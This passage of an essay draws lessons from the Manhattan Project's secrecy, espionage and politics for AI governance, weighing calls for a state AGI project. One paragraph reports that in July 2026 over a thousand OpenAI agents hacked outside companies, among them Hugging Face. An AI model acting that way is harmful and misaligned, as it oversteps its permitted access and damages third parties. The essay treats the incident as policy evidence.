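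The physicists tried again to restrict publication on fission in 1940, with much more success. They were now more willing because of the war, and they needed agreement only within the United States. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee passed the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually under their original dates, so that the physicists who wrote them would still get credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

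Physicists had already held back two important results that spring. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured the absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out that a reactor could make a new fissile element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper, but two Berkeley physicists published the first step in that process in June because they had not seen the connection with fission.

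Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concludes that they probably slowed the German programme in expectation, meaning on the evidence available at the time. In practice they may have made little difference, because that programme fell far behind for other reasons. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) gives another reason to doubt their effect. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names vanished from the journals.

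The censorship had a more lasting effect on institutions. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943 from self-censorship to journal review, then to secrecy run by the civilian government and finally by the Army. Those who set up the early controls expected them to be temporary. Even military planners thought that most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but it continued under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act.

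### Compartmentalisation and the Los Alamos exception

Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information their task requires. The National Defense Research Committee adopted the practice in 1940, when it copied the armed services' security rules. Groves inherited it and applied it to a far larger organisation. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. The National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, says that the project's leaders wanted to keep Germany from speeding up its own work or sabotaging theirs, and to use the bomb with complete surprise.

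Groves also wanted people to concentrate on their own jobs. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of the project's many components. That view would have given him little reason to let scientists at one site spend time on problems at another.

But Groves put speed ahead of security when the two conflicted. Robert Oppenheimer, his choice to run Los Alamos, had given money to Communist causes in the 1930s, and several of his relatives had been party members. An Army investigator reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered that he be cleared the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

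Oppenheimer accepted tight controls between Los Alamos and the outside world in return for free discussion inside the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* sets out the rules he had established by June 1943. Anyone whose work would benefit from a document could read it, and nobody regulated conversation. Scientists heard about one another's problems at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that they were discussing too much of the wider project, and the compromise was to admit scientists but not technicians. He still barred discussion of engineering details at Oak Ridge and of production schedules, although the bomb designers needed to know how much material they would get and when.

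The most detailed complaint about compartmentalisation came from Szilard, by then at the project's Chicago laboratory. His notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), describe what happened at Columbia after officials restricted discussion in the autumn of 1940. He and Fermi had measured how uranium behaves when neutrons strike it, while Harold Urey, at the same university, was studying how to separate uranium-235. Szilard wrote that because the two groups could not talk freely, neither realised that a small amount of separated uranium-235 would make a bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects together, did realise it, and the American government learned of it from them in 1941.

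The dates only partly support this charge. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in March 1940, months before the restrictions began at Columbia, and the Americans had missed the idea while they were still free to talk. They may have lost some of the following year to compartmentalisation, but it can't explain why they were behind in the first place. Szilard was also too pessimistic about the Hanford reactors and the K-25 diffusion plant. He gave each roughly even odds of working, and both worked.

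Secrecy also made it harder to check for the risk of accidents. In the summer of 1942 Teller wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. He and his colleagues did the calculations and convinced themselves that it could not. They were right, but as Ord points out, no outsider could review their work, and they all wanted the bomb to succeed. He compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which experienced weapons scientists overlooked a reaction in the fuel and the explosion was three times as large as they expected. A project that keeps its most dangerous experiments secret needs some other source of independent review.

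### What the spies passed on

Groves's security officers read mail, listened to telephone calls and watched the towns around Los Alamos. They caught no spies there, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*, and nobody knew about the spies for the first five years of the atomic age.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British programme in 1941, agreed to work for the Soviet Union while in Britain, and came to Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944. He passed on detailed designs for the plutonium bomb, which worked by implosion, using shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it could sustain a chain reaction. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, independently described the design to the Soviets, which helped them confirm what Fuchs said. David Greenglass, a machinist, described the explosive charges he was helping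 to make. Others reported from Oak Ridge, Canada and the office of a British minister.

Fuchs and Greenglass could have leaked information about implosion even without Oppenheimer's openness, because both worked on it and would have known about it under the strictest need-to-know rule. Greenglass, as a technician, could not attend the colloquium. Compartmentalisation limits what a randomly chosen spy can learn, but it does much less against a spy whose own job requires knowing the secret.

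Most of the spies acted from conviction, and the Soviet Union was a wartime ally that openly received American weapons and industrial information. According to Ord, Soviet recruiters had more success appealing to the good of the world than offering money. Investigators have trouble detecting that kind of motive because it leaves no unexplained bank deposits.

The information reached Moscow quickly. Most of the dates below come from Ord.

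| Finding | Americans or British had it | Soviets had it |
|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible (MAUD report) | July 1941 | September 1941 |
| A reactor can run on unenriched uranium | December 1942 (first working reactor) | March 1943 |
| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 |
| Detailed design of the implosion bomb | July 1945 (first test) | October 1945 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Historians often estimate that spying saved it one to two years. Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known history of the bomb, estimates two years, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945.

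These estimates are uncertain because the Soviets also had very little uranium. The head of their programme said that ore captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. If the shortage of ore was holding them back, learning the design earlier may have saved less time than it appears.

The American government also disclosed a good deal deliberately. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. Groves expected scientists to talk once they went home, so he wanted a public line between what they could discuss and what could send them to prison. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb neutrons and slow or stop the reaction. The second edition omitted it, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned from the deletion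 that the problem was important.

### Whether leaks leave time for safety work

This record is the basis of Ord's warning against leaving AI safety work until just before AGI. He argues that key ideas would leak from even a group as secure as Los Alamos within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the developer almost no lead in which to work on safety.

The dates mostly fit his range, although the idea of making plutonium took nearly three years to reach Moscow. The weak step in his argument is the inference that stolen ideas mean a lost lead. The Soviets had a detailed bomb design by October 1945 but needed almost four more years to explode a bomb, because they had to find uranium and build reactors. A developer with a four-year lead in AI would have plenty of time for late safety work.

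How well Ord's argument applies to AGI therefore depends on what a thief takes. A stolen training method is like a stolen bomb design, because the thief still needs the means to use it. A thief who took finished model weights could catch up far faster than the Soviets did.

Ord acknowledges the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and it had an unusual number of foreign sympathisers. He still guesses that spying will remain effective and hard to defend against. The other wartime powers provide little evidence either way, because most of them hardly tried.

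Ord's advice is sounder than his estimate of the lead. Groves believed he was keeping his secrets and learned only years later that he was wrong. An AGI project that postponed its safety work would be relying on a lead it could not reliably measure.

### The German bomb

Many of the scientists joined the project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Frisch and Peierls wrote in 1940 that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the best answer was to have one too. German scientists had discovered fission, and the German army had a secret uranium project by the spring of 1939. The Germans kept pace at first. They understood the value of plutonium by July 1940, and in April 1942 they measured a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, three months before the Americans did.

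In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full production programme for a bomb, largely because their physicists and armaments officials thought it would come too late to affect the war. The Nazis had also driven many of Germany's best physicists abroad, and several had joined the Allied projects. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants that December. More than 99% of American spending on the bomb came after the German decision.

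The Allies did not know this, partly because they made little effort to find out. Ord is puzzled that they repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water but spied so little on the programme itself. The Americans did not send a serious mission to look for German laboratories until after the Normandy landings in 1944, when it followed the advancing troops.

In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, heard from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. The rest of the laboratory carried on, although by Rotblat's account the others had much the same information. By then the project had another purpose. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum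 by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help to win the war sooner and that the United States would be safer if it kept its lead.

A similar mistake drove a later American crash programme. In the late 1950s officials feared a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in rockets that could carry nuclear warheads between continents. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have hundreds of these missiles by about 1961. The United States had about forty that year. Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later recalled that a secret 1961 estimate found the Soviets had four.

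The two cases have become a warning against a race to AGI. Each time, capable people with good intentions believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and they mainly made a dangerous weapon arrive sooner. Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct, because few people could see the evidence and those who doubted it could lose their clearances. On this argument, an American AGI project that began from fear of a Chinese one could make the same mistake. Governments should first establish whether the rival is racing at all, for example by tracking its computing centres and watching for leading researchers who stop publishing.

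Two well-chosen cases can't show how often such fears are wrong. American officials also made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. And scientists may have had less power to start or prevent the race than the warning implies. Wellerstein doubts that the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which Szilard helped to write and Albert Einstein signed, changed the timing of the bomb much. It led to the slow uranium committee, and he thinks some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar one. The turning point was the British report of 1941. But that report grew out of a memorandum by two refugees who feared a German bomb, so the mistaken belief still mattered.

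The usual reply is that the scientists had to act on what they knew. Frisch said after the war that the idea of a bomb was reasonably obvious and that some Germans were very probably working on it. Ord agrees that racing was reasonable, because it would have been catastrophic if only Germany had the bomb, but adds that signs of the American work sped up the German programme slightly. But Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

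I have no good answer to Frisch's argument as it applied in 1941, when nobody outside Germany could rule out a German bomb. But his argument applies only to the decision to start. It doesn't excuse spending almost $2 billion on a race while making so little effort to learn whether Germany was in it, or explain why nearly everyone stayed on the project after the autumn of 1944.

### Scientists and the use of the bomb

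After Roosevelt reserved policy on the bomb for his Top Policy Group in October 1941, Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, participants at a meeting that December agreed that international relations were the president's responsibility and that Bush would deal only with technical matters.

Szilard ignored the rule. In March 1945 he prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt, arguing, according to the CERN Courier, that atomic bombs would matter far more after the war than during it. Einstein wrote to ask the president to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died in April before they could meet. Szilard went instead to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

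Scientists did have an official way to advise the government by then. In May, Secretary of War Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to make recommendations on the bomb, with a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work. In June the committee asked the panel whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The panel considered several ideas from its members and their colleagues and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

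A group at Chicago under the physicist James Franck disagreed. The Franck Report of June 1945, to which Szilard contributed, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would damage trust and set off an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work on the reactors and had more time to think about the future than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were preparing the first test.

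Szilard then circulated a petition. In his first version, he opposed any use of the bomb on Japan. He and 69 others signed a milder final version, dated 17 July. According to the Nuclear Museum, the signers argued that attacks could not be justified until Japan had seen detailed peace terms and had a chance to surrender. They also asked Truman to consider the danger of an arms race.

Szilard's petition never reached Truman. Groves was already looking for evidence against Szilard while it circulated. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents this with a letter to Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard. Ord writes that Groves later dismissed many of the signatories.

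The scientists might well have lost the argument anyway. Truman wanted to avoid the enormous casualties his advisers expected from an invasion of Japan, and *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a newspaper account of the dispute, says that most officials would not consider anything that might prolong the war. The four scientists with the best access to the government had also endorsed military use of the bomb. Secrecy clearly narrowed the discussion, but the evidence that it changed the decision is much weaker.

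There is better evidence that secrecy harmed decisions while the project was under way. Szilard complained to Bush of what he called the "exclusion principle", under which officials gave authority to people who knew only what others had told them and withheld it from those who knew the work directly. When Compton took charge at Chicago, for example, another official kept control of buying his materials. Every scientist at a meeting on the subject thought this could wreck the laboratory, but nobody recorded their view or sent it to Bush, who pieced it together from private conversations. Szilard had his own reasons to complain, since his superiors had turned down some of his favourite designs, but others had similar trouble. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who chaired the uranium committee, locked up the British report that a bomb was feasible without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant,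 an Australian physicist, had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

British security rules could be just as awkward. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls could not join the committee that studied their own memorandum because they were refugees. The committee's chairman got round this by making them consultants.

Secrecy left Truman very little time to think about the bomb. He had been vice president for almost three months but knew next to nothing about it when he became president. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, fifteen weeks before Hiroshima. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude from the years 1944 to 1951 that secrecy is likely to play an important, and perhaps harmful, role in governing powerful technologies (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*,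 2023).

Ord thinks excluding the scientists was a large mistake, because much of the best early thinking about nuclear policy came from them. He suggests that the government could have commissioned written advice from scientists while making clear that it might not follow the advice. This would have reduced secrecy very little, since the scientists already knew about the bomb. Bush, who had enforced the original ban, was offering such advice himself by September 1945. He told Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

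## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Americans were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI before the current AI companies had much to sell. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from about 2019, Martin and Halina complained that such calls were already common. They mention Ron Brachman, who had run cognitive systems research at DARPA, the American military's research agency, and who thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build a system as competent as a three-year-old. DARPA had just announced that it would invest $2 billion in AI over five years. The bomb cost about the same number of dollars, but in the 1940s each dollar was worth far more.

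Federal officials now use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" too. They and their advisers mean quite different things by it, and most aren't asking for anything like the organisation Groves ran.

### What the callers want

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording doesn't specify who would own the result. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the idea as mobilising public and private talent around AI infrastructure. It adds that several agencies and companies want to combine this with multiyear contracts for the leading developers. The government would then be a very large customer, and the companies would presumably keep their models.

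Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the phrase more loosely. Gibbons notes that Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, while visiting Oak Ridge, where the wartime project enriched its uranium. Private companies had already begun this race, so his version needed no new programme. That July he expanded it to include a revival of nuclear power to supply the electricity.

Others use the name for research or safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes bringing together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the wartime project's real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying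 them.

A government could do any of this without controlling who builds AGI. The best-known argument for state control came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

### A government project by 2028

Aschenbrenner predicted in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The researchers would not necessarily become military employees, because the government might hire the companies as it hires Boeing or Lockheed Martin to build aircraft, or form a joint venture with AI developers and cloud providers. After the most dangerous period, he expected private firms to develop the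 civilian uses, as they did with nuclear power and jet aircraft.

Aschenbrenner, like Groves, would leave much of the work to contractors. But unlike in ordinary procurement, the government would have the final say over when to train a model, when to use it and who may hold its weights.

He presents this mainly as a forecast. He expects officials to react slowly at first, as they did to uranium in 1939 and to Covid in early 2020, and then to act very quickly once they can no longer deny the danger. He thinks something frightening will probably convince them, such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself, or the government discovering that Chinese spies have infiltrated the companies.

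One of these things happened in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked outside companies. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), over 1,300 employees of frontier developers then signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". By early October the government had responded with a voluntary accord and a task force.

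This counts somewhat against the forecast, because the government left the companies in charge even after a frightening demonstration. But Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, and Roosevelt took more than three years after setting up his first uranium committee to approve full-scale plants. The July incident may also have been too mild to test Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### What Washington has set up

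The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, has the strongest claim to the label of any official programme. In the order he described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?*. A government web page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the mission brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Two of those laboratories, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as wartime sites.

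The mission has a different purpose from the wartime project, though. Its scientists' stated task is to use AI to solve scientific problems, not to build AGI. CAFE finds it telling that Trump compared the programme to a bomb project rather than to Apollo or the Human Genome Project, either of which would have described it better.

The mission's financing also looks very different from the Manhattan Project's. In the 1940s the government paid its contractors' full costs and took on their risks, whereas several leading AI developers have pledged $2.4 billion in compute to this government programme, according to Townhall. The four companies that spend the most on AI data centres together spend that much in a little over a day.

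Ownership has also changed since the Manhattan Project, when the government controlled the research patents. The South China Morning Post notes that the Genesis order instead directs the energy secretary to secure access to "proprietary" data sets and calls for clear policies on who may own and sell the results. The newspaper likens Washington to a customer standing in line. This understates the capacity of the national laboratories, which have their own scientists and supercomputers, but it fairly describes the government's position on frontier models.

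In the White House accord of late September 2026, the companies' leaders signed a commitment to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Townhall reports that each developer also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories.

The accord gave the government no command over the companies. But evaluators inside an AI company could check its work, which no outsider could do in the Manhattan Project when Teller and his colleagues calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This would depend on the company showing the evaluators enough, which a moral commitment can't guarantee.

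On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name is little guide to the technology, because days earlier Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains. He had promised to model the new body on the Space Force, a branch of the military, but the body he announced is closer to a committee. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

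The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses under existing law. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force will not be a research laboratory.

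| Feature of the Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | White House accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state directs the builders | In part, for scientific uses of AI | No, the companies police themselves | No, it coordinates and advises |
| The state owns the results | Unsettled | No | It produces only advice |
| One clear technical goal | No, many scientific problems | No | No |
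| Secrecy | A public programme | Outsiders enter the laboratories | Public consultation |

Like the wartime Military Policy Committee, the Force has few layers between it and the president, but that committee oversaw a vast construction programme. The uranium committee of 1939 is a closer match. It was a small official group that looked into a technology other people were developing, though it did eventually lead to a bomb project.

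The government's latest step also leaves development in private hands. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Engadget also expects the newly elected Democratic majorities to investigate the companies. Those majorities would have a say in any project that needed trillions of dollars.

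### One project or several

A more practical question than what to call such a project is whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AGI efforts into one. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

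Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone justifies a government project. He argues that a private company probably can't stop a determined Chinese effort to steal its weights, and that defending them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave and physical protection for the data centres. The wartime record only partly supports this, because Groves had most of these powers and Fuchs still passed the bomb's design to Moscow. Merging the companies would leave fewer places to guard, but one spy could then steal the best work of all of them.

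The government could also require vetting and guards at several separate companies, as it already does with the firms that build its weapons. Security is therefore a good argument for heavy government involvement, but a much weaker one for merging the companies.

A merger would do more to create time for safety work. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and a year ahead of China. If it pauses to fix a safety problem, it loses first place after two months. A single American project could pause for almost a year before China caught up. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead, and he doubts that competing companies would coordinate well enough to do it.

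The companies have since shown some willingness to try. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Dario Amodei's call for slower progress within days of it, according to a Townhall column. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and competition law could make a real agreement risky. The column dismisses as dubious a request for an antitrust exemption so that companies could operate safely. But a narrow exemption would be a far smaller step than merging the whole industry, so it seems worth trying first.

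A merged project would also need leaders who were willing to slow down when they had a lead. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after its scientists had reason to think there was no German bomb. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official who believes that may treat a year's lead as a reason to go faster.

Advocates of a state project also care about who would control AGI. Aschenbrenner objects to leaving a technology with such military power under the command of a chief executive, who might be able to use it to overthrow the government. He argues that elected governments have laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, and that these checks have held for a long time. The special governance structures of AI companies, he notes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. To the objection that a state project gives the government too much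 power, he replies that nobody tries to restrain the government by giving private companies nuclear arsenals.

That is a strong reply to anyone who trusts the companies, but it holds only if the state's restraints work. The nuclear chain of command he admires gives the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with this authority, that members of Congress have proposed limits on using it to strike first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Officers can refuse illegal orders, but only while a leader needs them. AI systems that did their work would leave fewer people able to refuse. If there were several projects, at least somebody outside the government would have comparable AI.

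If several companies had comparable AI, a handful of executives would still hold enormous power without answering to voters. Forethought recommends that researchers try to improve both possible outcomes rather than make a centralised project more likely. For example, it would help in either case to have a rule that no single person, whether president or chief executive, can order the most capable models to act in secret.

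A national crash programme could also provoke China. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) warn that it would intensify a race the United States might lose. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the research institute RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They point out that AI needs enormous construction projects, which China is good at. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. American export controls on chips help the United States, but China can use larger numbers of older chips and run them more efficiently.

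A more direct danger follows from Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states deter each other by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. If the theory is right, a government that gathers its best researchers and chips in one place gives its rivals an obvious target and a reason to attack it. The best reply is that China is probably racing already, and private data centres are targets too. A single project might also make an agreement between rivals easier, since each side would have fewer sites to inspect. But that helps only if the government wants an agreement, and most people who call for a Manhattan Project want their country to win the race.

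Another worry is that a merger would end the competition that has driven AI forward. A single organisation can still try several technical routes, as the Manhattan Project did, but that project dropped the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium. When one committee controls the funding, nobody else can afford to continue with an idea it drops. Having several companies gives some protection against this mistake, but less if they all use similar methods.

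It may also be too late for a government to have a true monopoly on AI. The technology was already outside government control when Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, considered whether governments could control its development by themselves. A government could still control the most expensive models, since very few organisations can afford to train them, but it would be taking over an industry with customers and shareholders.

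A government might not need to control all of AI development. Every modern weapon depends on electricity, steel and computing, and governments mostly buy these from private industry while guarding the secret final steps of making the weapon. Whether this approach can work for AI depends on how much a military must add to a general model before the model becomes dangerous. If the important additions are secret data and special equipment, the state can guard those and leave the rest alone. If the model is dangerous as soon as it finishes training, its weights need something close to military protection. July's hacking suggests that general models can already do real damage without help from a military.

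As a compromise, RAND advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open while the path to superintelligence remains uncertain. The money could go, for example, to monitoring who has large amounts of compute, ways to verify international agreements, and emergency plans. This account relies on a summary of RAND's paper by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in what the United States decides. These preparations would let the government centralise quickly if it had to, but also if it had bad reasons to, so Congress would have to decide in advance who can activate such plans.

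### Testing the critics

Martin and Halina give five reasons why AI is not like the Manhattan Project, and the one about money has held up worst. They wrote that AI funding was nowhere near the concentrated spending of the 1940s, and that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could provide so much. Private companies have since spent far more than that. This disproves the claim that AI can't attract such sums, but it also removes one of the original reasons for a government project.

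They also argue that physicists had done the hard science before 1942, so the project could concentrate on engineering, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence. A defender of an AI Manhattan Project can answer that AI developers have made great progress anyway, largely by training bigger models on more data. The contrast with physics is also weaker than this argument suggests, since the first reactor ran only after the Army had taken over the project. But the gap in understanding still matters for safety, because engineers who don't know why a system works will have trouble predicting when it will behave badly.

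Their argument about goals has held up better. Everyone at Los Alamos knew they had succeeded when the first test bomb exploded, but there is no agreed way to recognise AGI, so a government project to build it could declare success early or keep asking for money indefinitely. Congress could partly fix this by funding specific abilities or safety standards, but then it would no longer be funding a race to AGI.

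Martin and Halina also argue that the bomb project could gather most of the relevant experts in one place because many had fled Europe and nearly all feared Hitler. AI researchers work for rival companies, and when the essay appeared they felt no comparable fear. Many people now fear AI, but that is not a reason to expect support for a crash programme. Townhall cites a September poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Roosevelt did not have to persuade the public because the bomb project was secret.

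Chessen and Martell accept the need for a national programme but would model it on Apollo, the civilian effort that put Americans on the Moon. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Their main argument is that a country benefits from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the economy, so they would fund AI education, advisers to help small businesses adopt AI, shared scientific data, more power stations and research into designs that companies neglect. They also argue that an open programme would keep the public's trust. Nuclear power, they say, lost that trust through its association with weapons, even though it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years.

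Chessen and Martell's spending programme is sensible, but Apollo is a less peaceful model than they suggest, since the United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. Nuclear power also lost trust because of accidents, which openness would not have prevented. The best argument against an open programme is that a thief who took the model weights would have most of what it had built, and Apollo had no equivalent. Chessen and Martell partly concede this, since they expect the most expensive models to become critical national assets that need protection from theft. Their open programme would therefore need a closed part, and they say little about who would run it.

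The economic historian Adam Tooze objects that people invoke the Manhattan Project for comfort when they are uncertain, because everyone knows that it ended in victory. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), which summarises his *Financial Times* column of the day before, he adds that the two projects have quite different political economies. Government officials and scientists ran the bomb project with public money, while AI runs on what he calls "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He observes in the column that when the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for rules, people immediately suspect them of protecting their own businesses.

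Supporters of a state project can accept nearly all of this and use it to argue for their side. If private finance makes AI development reckless, the government could take over development and remove the profit motive. But public money also creates bad incentives. Tooze notes that private contractors received much of the $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on the nuclear arms race up to 1996, and that they worked hard to keep Washington alarmed.

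His most persuasive argument is that halting AI development might crash the stock market. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have done so. Shares in the companies spending the most on AI have already fallen sharply merely because investors disliked their results. A government that nationalised the companies would also take on this problem.

Critics also draw different lessons from the scientists' experience. Martin and Halina think that technical experts have little influence over how governments use what they build, and they see this as the one strong similarity between AI and the bomb. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece, argues instead that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. The wartime record supports both claims, since physicists did a great deal to get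 the project started but had almost no say in how the bomb was used once it was ready.

For now, AI researchers can speak out more freely than Manhattan Project scientists could. The 1,300 employees who signed this year's letter could publish it, while Szilard's petition circulated in secret and never reached the president. AI researchers would probably lose that freedom in the kind of project Aschenbrenner describes, where the government would vet and monitor the core researchers and restrict their ability to leave.

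## The failed plan for an international atomic authority

On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep atomic weapons to itself and that there was no adequate defence against them. The next month Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy, so the American government needed a proposal for it.

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the question to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority; Robert Oppenheimer; Chester Barnard, the president of a telephone company; and one executive each from General Electric and the chemical firm Monsanto. They expected only to list the options, but after seven weeks they had agreed on one. Their plan of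 March 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, describes an organisation that would develop a dangerous technology itself and keep everyone else from doing so.

### Why inspection was not enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first examined, and unanimously rejected, the obvious scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would find the same equipment in honest and dishonest countries and would have to guess what its owners intended.

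A single gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as people in other countries would.

The consultants also doubted that capable people would become inspectors. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they inspected, or they could miss a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But few talented physicists would choose auditing as a career, and the consultants feared that it would attract the sort of men who had once joined Prohibition squads. Countries would also still be competing for uranium, and each would have a reason to cheat first because it would suspect the others of cheating.

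### Owner, laboratory and licensing office

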